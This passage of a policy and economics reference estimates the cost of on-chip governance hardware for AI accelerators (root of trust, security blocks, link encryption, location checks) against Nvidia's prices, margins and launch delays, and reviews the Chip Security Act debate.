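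The cost of security blocks depends mainly on whether the die is full. The largest version takes 34.8 mm² across both dies. That costs $42 if the dies can grow, $137 if they are full and the chipmaker can make up the lost performance with more accelerators, and $855 if it can't. The number of blocks matters almost as much. With 1,000 blocks on each die instead of 10,000, the highest cost would fall from $855 to about $108. At low volumes, engineering matters more than either factor. At $40 million, it would exceed all the other costs for any vendor that sells fewer than about 46,000 units.

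The slowdown from encryption is by far the largest item in the full system's cost, at up to $5,200. It applies only to training across several accelerators, and only if the buyer would otherwise leave encryption off. A developer that already encrypts its links to protect its models would lose no extra speed, and the high total would fall to about $2,700. The silicon figure leaves out masking for the encryption engines, which would raise it.

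Wafer prices hardly matter in any of the cases. A 20% rise in them would add about $4 to the low estimate for security blocks. Tom's Hardware reports a 20% rise in packaging prices, which would add about $220 to the cost of a B200, since Epoch puts its packaging at $1,100. That is more than the low estimate for any of the three cases when costs are spread over a million units.

### Published costs per chip

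No proposal gives a cost per chip for a finished design. The closest figure is the $5,000 ceiling for the 2024 flexHEG proof of concept, which is within the range for the full system. But the prototype's price is a poor guide to mass-production cost, because a production version could replace the prototype's separate AI processor with a few square millimetres of silicon.

The US government has not published a figure either, although Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which might require such hardware. The act would make exporters add security mechanisms to the AI chip supply chain, possibly including location trackers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the federal cost at $12 million over 2026–2031, which would pay for about ten extra staff to write rules and process licences.

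CBO's estimate leaves out the cost of the mechanisms because exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and the law that governs these estimates doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate on companies. CBO counted only a duty on some other firms to supply information, which it expected to cost less than the legal threshold for private-sector mandates, $214 million a year. If the mechanisms did count, whether they passed the threshold would depend on the design. For a million exported accelerators a year, the root of trust and security blocks would cost between $30 million and $912 million.

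An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would fill part of this gap. It would require an analysis of what chip security mechanisms would cost and a recommended set of mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective.

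## How does the added cost compare with accelerator prices and margins?

Running governance functions on a chip's existing security processor would cost at most 0.03% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. A root of trust with security blocks would cost between 0.1% and 2.3% of the price, and the full system, with workload checks, link encryption and an enclosure, between 0.4% and about 20%. These figures are for a vendor that sells a million accelerators and launches on time. For a company as large as Nvidia, launching a flagship chip one week late could cost more than designing the governance block.

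### What an accelerator sells for and what it costs to make

Nvidia does not publish list prices. When it announced the Blackwell generation in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip. He later said prices would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's partners had charged about the same for the older H100 when supply was tightest. Huang's range is more than two years old, and newer chips may well sell for more.

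The $6,400 that Epoch AI estimates for making a B200 is far lower, and breaks down as follows:

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Everything else (own subtraction) | $1,500 | 23% |

The last row covers power hardware, the circuit board, final assembly and testing, and the parts lost when packaging fails. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar total of about $6,000, and about $3,100 for the H100.

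The uncertainty in memory cost is larger than most of the silicon costs in this comparison. Epoch AI assumes $14 to $17 per GB, so the cost of 192 GB could vary by 192 × $3 = $576. The largest version of the security blocks would add $42 of silicon if the dies had room to grow.

Packaging affects the cost of governance blocks more directly, because a failed package wastes the dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes 65% to 95% of packages work. Suppose 80% do, and adding a chiplet or sensor reduces this to 79%. The dies and memory cost $3,800, so the loss per good accelerator would rise by $3,800 ÷ 0.79 − $3,800 ÷ 0.80 ≈ $60. A cheap part inside the package could therefore add more cost, through failed packages, than a much larger circuit on the main die.

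Epoch AI's production cost of $6,400 implies a gross margin of about 80% on the chip, or a price of about $32,000 ($6,400 ÷ 0.2). That cost excludes research and software, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's real margins to be lower because most Blackwell revenue comes from larger subsystems. Nvidia did report a lower gross margin, 74.8%, for the quarter to 25 October 2026, on revenue of $115.8 billion. It expects 71–72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Compared with that expected drop of about three points, $42 of extra silicon on a $40,000 accelerator would lower the margin by only 0.1 points.

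The engineering cost would not affect gross margin, because companies count research and development as an operating expense. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or about $101 million a day. The top of Petrie and Aarne's budget, $100 million, is about one day of that spending and at most 1% of the more than $10 billion that Huang said Nvidia had spent on its modern GPU designs.

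### The three cases as shares of price and profit

The table compares the three cases with a B200 that sells for $40,000 and costs $6,400 to make, which leaves $33,600 of gross profit. It spreads engineering costs over a million units. The shares are this reference's own calculations.

| Case | Added cost | Share of production cost | Share of price | Share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security processor | $2–10 | 0.03–0.2% | 0.005–0.03% | 0.006–0.03% |
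| Root of trust and security blocks | $30–912 | 0.5–14% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.1–2.7% |
| Workload checks, link encryption and enclosure | $142–7,874 | 2–123% | 0.4–19.7% | 0.4–23% |

The production-cost column makes the expensive cases look worse than they are. The full system's $7,874 cost is 123% of the accelerator's production cost, but it would not double the bill for parts because most of it is the value of slower training. The buyer loses that value in performance, or the seller loses it through a lower price. Price and gross profit are better comparisons for such losses.

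Assuming an accelerator price of $30,000 instead of $40,000 makes little difference to the added cost as a share of price, because the value of lost performance falls with the price. The highest share for security blocks stays at 2.3%, and the highest for the full system rises slightly to 20.2%.

### Would buyers accept it?

Petrie and Aarne guess in a footnote to their flexHEG paper that the threshold for a significant burden on developers might be a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% with "high-level buy-in". On a $40,000 accelerator, these come to $400–800, $2,000 and $8,000.

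Reusing the security processor passes easily at any scale near a million units. The root of trust with security blocks passes the typical threshold except at the top of its range, where the die is full and the chipmaker can't make more accelerators to compensate. With 1,000 security blocks per die instead of 10,000, it would pass even in that case.

The full system's cost ranges from trivial to the most that Petrie and Aarne think a determined government could get buyers to accept. If the developer already encrypts its links, the highest cost falls to about $2,700, or 6.7% of the accelerator's price, which is still above the threshold for a regulated product.

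The footnote doesn't specify which cost the percentages refer to. But one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that the hardware should not significantly increase the total cost of a data centre, which also includes buildings, power and networks. If accelerators were half of that total (an illustrative share), $2,700 per accelerator would be about 3.3% of the total, below the 5% threshold.

A slowdown does not shrink in this way, because a developer whose training runs 13% slower needs 1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15 times as much of everything, including buildings and electricity, to finish on time. Encrypted training links alone could therefore use up most of the 20% allowance on a data-centre basis, even though the encryption circuits cost a few dollars. A designer trying to keep flexHEG acceptable should focus more on the speed of the links than on the size of the blocks.

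### What a week's delay costs

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, up from about $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July. Dividing each by 13 weeks gives $8.3 billion and $6.8 billion a week. These figures overstate the weekly cost of delaying a flagship chip, because older chips would keep selling.

A better starting point is the newest generation. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A week's slip at that rate would defer:

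- revenue: $20 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $1.5 billion
- gross profit at a 74.8% margin: about $1.15 billion

Nvidia would probably still receive most of this money, but later. Customers who have planned a data centre around a chip can wait a week, and some would buy the previous generation in the meantime if Nvidia had enough wafers and memory to make more of it. Its permanent loss depends on how many buyers go elsewhere, how quickly it can catch up, and whether the next generation still arrives on schedule, shortening the late chip's sales life.

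| What happens to the week's sales | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All arrive three months late, at an assumed 10% annual cost of capital | $1.15 billion × 10% × ¼ | $29 million |
| 5% never happen | $1.15 billion × 5% | $58 million |
| 20% never happen | $1.15 billion × 20% | $230 million |
| All disappear | $1.15 billion × 100% | $1.15 billion |

The engineering for a root of trust and security blocks would cost $9 million to $40 million. Losing 3.5% of one week's sales ($40 million of $1.15 billion) would cost as much as the upper figure. Weekly sales will grow as production increases, so delaying the whole schedule would cost more than the table shows.

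A delay would add the cost of unused parts, because the chip's maker would still have to pay for the memory it ordered. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion by the end of October, mostly because of long-term memory contracts, and $69 billion of that falls due by late January.

If a fault in the governance block forced a respin that delayed the accelerator by 13 weeks, and 5% of the sales in that period never happened, the loss would be 13 × $58 million ≈ $750 million. The earlier estimates put the chance of such a fault at 3% to 26%, so the expected cost is about $22 million to $195 million, or $22 to $195 per chip over a million chips. Adding $195 to the highest cost of the security blocks would raise the total from 2.3% to 2.8% of the price. The true figure is probably lower, since most chips need a respin anyway.

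A chipmaker would drop a late block rather than hold back a chip worth $1.5 billion a week, unless it faced a legal deadline or had been promised sales that depend on the block. Firmware on an existing processor carries much less risk of delaying the chip because engineers can finish it after the silicon has shipped.

### Why smaller vendors pay more

The table shows how many accelerators a smaller vendor would need to sell, at $40,000 each, to keep the engineering cost alone within each burden threshold.

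| One-off cost | Within 2% ($800) | Within 5% ($2,000) | Within 20% ($8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 12,500 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| $40 million | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| $100 million | 125,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

A vendor selling 10,000 accelerators would pay $921 to $4,872 per chip for the root of trust and security blocks, or 2.3% to 12.2% of each accelerator's price. Even the lowest of these costs would exceed the typical threshold.

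Smaller vendors may also have thinner margins. The comparison leaves out AMD's results for the same quarter, so this example uses a hypothetical vendor with the same $6,400 production cost and a 50% margin. It charges $12,800 per accelerator, so lost performance costs it less than it costs Nvidia, but parts and engineering cost the same. At a volume of one million units, the most expensive security blocks would cost this vendor about $331 per accelerator, or 5.2% of its gross profit, compared with 2.7% for Nvidia. The most expensive full system would take 46% of its gross profit, compared with 23% for Nvidia.

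Delay could hurt a small vendor more as well. A company with one product has no older generation to sell while customers wait.

### What the industry objects to

Chipmakers have argued about this hardware mostly in response to the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026, rejecting "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and calling the features "complex, costly, and unproven" (SIA, 2026). Neither the association nor any chipmaker appears to have published a cost estimate.

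The objection about trust would remain even if the hardware were free. SIA warned that rushed legislation could damage global confidence in American chips. Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Only one commercial phone ever included it. The center also argues that location checks are unreliable at scale, because an owner can easily fake the location a chip reports.

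Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, predicts that doubts about reliability would push other countries away from American AI products, which could reduce sales. It instead favors giving more money and staff to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

By a rough calculation, losing 1% of sales would cost $400 million in revenue and about $300 million in gross profit for every million accelerators sold at $40,000. All but the most expensive versions of the security blocks would cost less than that. But no source estimates how many sales would be lost, and the firms predicting these losses have an interest in avoiding the rule.

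Chip designers would also face liability. Under the version of the Act that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, any violation would count as a breach of export-control law. If a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, regulators could also require a report after a reasonable time for repairs. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would place these duties on the companies that design chips and exempt those that only manufacture them. CBO expected the earlier House bill to lead to more licence denials and penalties, but for very few additional people and firms. A faulty check would still require a chipmaker to explain to regulators why thousands of its chips were missing from the record.

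### What supporters reply

Supporters respond to the cost objection by proposing location checks that run in software and need no new circuits, because existing chips can already answer timed signals from known servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that such a scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than $1 per chip across a million chips, or less than $100 per chip across 10,000. The institute's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls the approach feasible and relatively cheap.

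IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that these checks give regulators little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using the checks to decide where to send inspectors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which "would likely require significant additional R&D". But it argues that software is still a strong deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

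Nvidia's own conduct has weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said that company representatives had privately told him they could comply, though they "never put anything in writing" (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Then on 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software can track the location of processors for US government audits. Neither development shows whether thousands of security blocks or a sealed enclosure would be practical.

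On trust, the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, replies that the Act forbids backdoors and kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring them. Similarly, nothing in the June text directs the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. This is not a ban, because it leaves open what the secretary could do under other powers. The group also notes that companies could use periodic on-site audits instead, which would suit data centres with no outside connection.

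The reply to the objection about lost sales is that trustworthy checks could open markets. Under the June text, the secretary would have to recommend where export controls could become more flexible for products that include security mechanisms. CNAS proposed a similar exchange in 2024. At Nvidia's 74.8% margin, the extra sales needed to pay for each case, per million accelerators, would be:

- existing security processor, at most $10 million: $13 million in extra sales
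- root of trust and security blocks, at most $912 million: $1.2 billion, or 3% more sales
- full system, at most $7.9 billion: $10.5 billion, or 26% more sales

If the security blocks cost $30 million, the bottom of the range, extra sales of $40 million would be enough to cover them. The operator of a single large data centre could spend many times that on accelerators.

China is the obvious market, but it probably won't open soon. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter to October, and its forecast includes no Chinese data-centre computing revenue. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Southeast Asia looks more promising. The Commerce Department said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as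 Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business". If reliable location checks persuaded the department to relax those limits, the checks could easily pay for themselves.

### The Chip Security Act and its cost assessments

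As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

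The Act would have little effect on the costs calculated here, at least at first. Under the June text, companies could comply through audits, sworn statements or location checks. The text would not direct the secretary to require hardware changes for location checks, and the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States. A chipmaker could comply with the cheapest of the three cases, or with no governance block.

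The Act would, however, produce the first official estimates of what such mechanisms cost. The June text gives the commerce secretary 210 days to send them to Congress. If the president signed the bill in late December, the estimates would be due in July 2027, proposed rules in September and final rules by the end of that year.

A more detailed assessment would follow within two years and then every year for three years. It would cover methods of preventing tampering, including each method's cost, effect on performance, and any new vulnerabilities it might create. The secretary would also have to estimate what it would cost an adversary to defeat each method at scale. No published estimate yet compares the cost of a governance block with the cost of defeating it. After each assessment, the secretary would have up to two years to require stronger mechanisms on exported chips, so new requirements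 could come around the end of 2030.

The secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, harmed national security and left existing export powers unable to deal with foreign rivals' chips. Congress would have to receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before any waiver.

CBO's $12 million estimate covers only government staff, so it would not help in estimating the cost of a stricter proposal that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. Under that proposal, every advanced processor would need a valid licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. This would require at least firmware on the security processor, and probably the security blocks as well if the owner were hostile.
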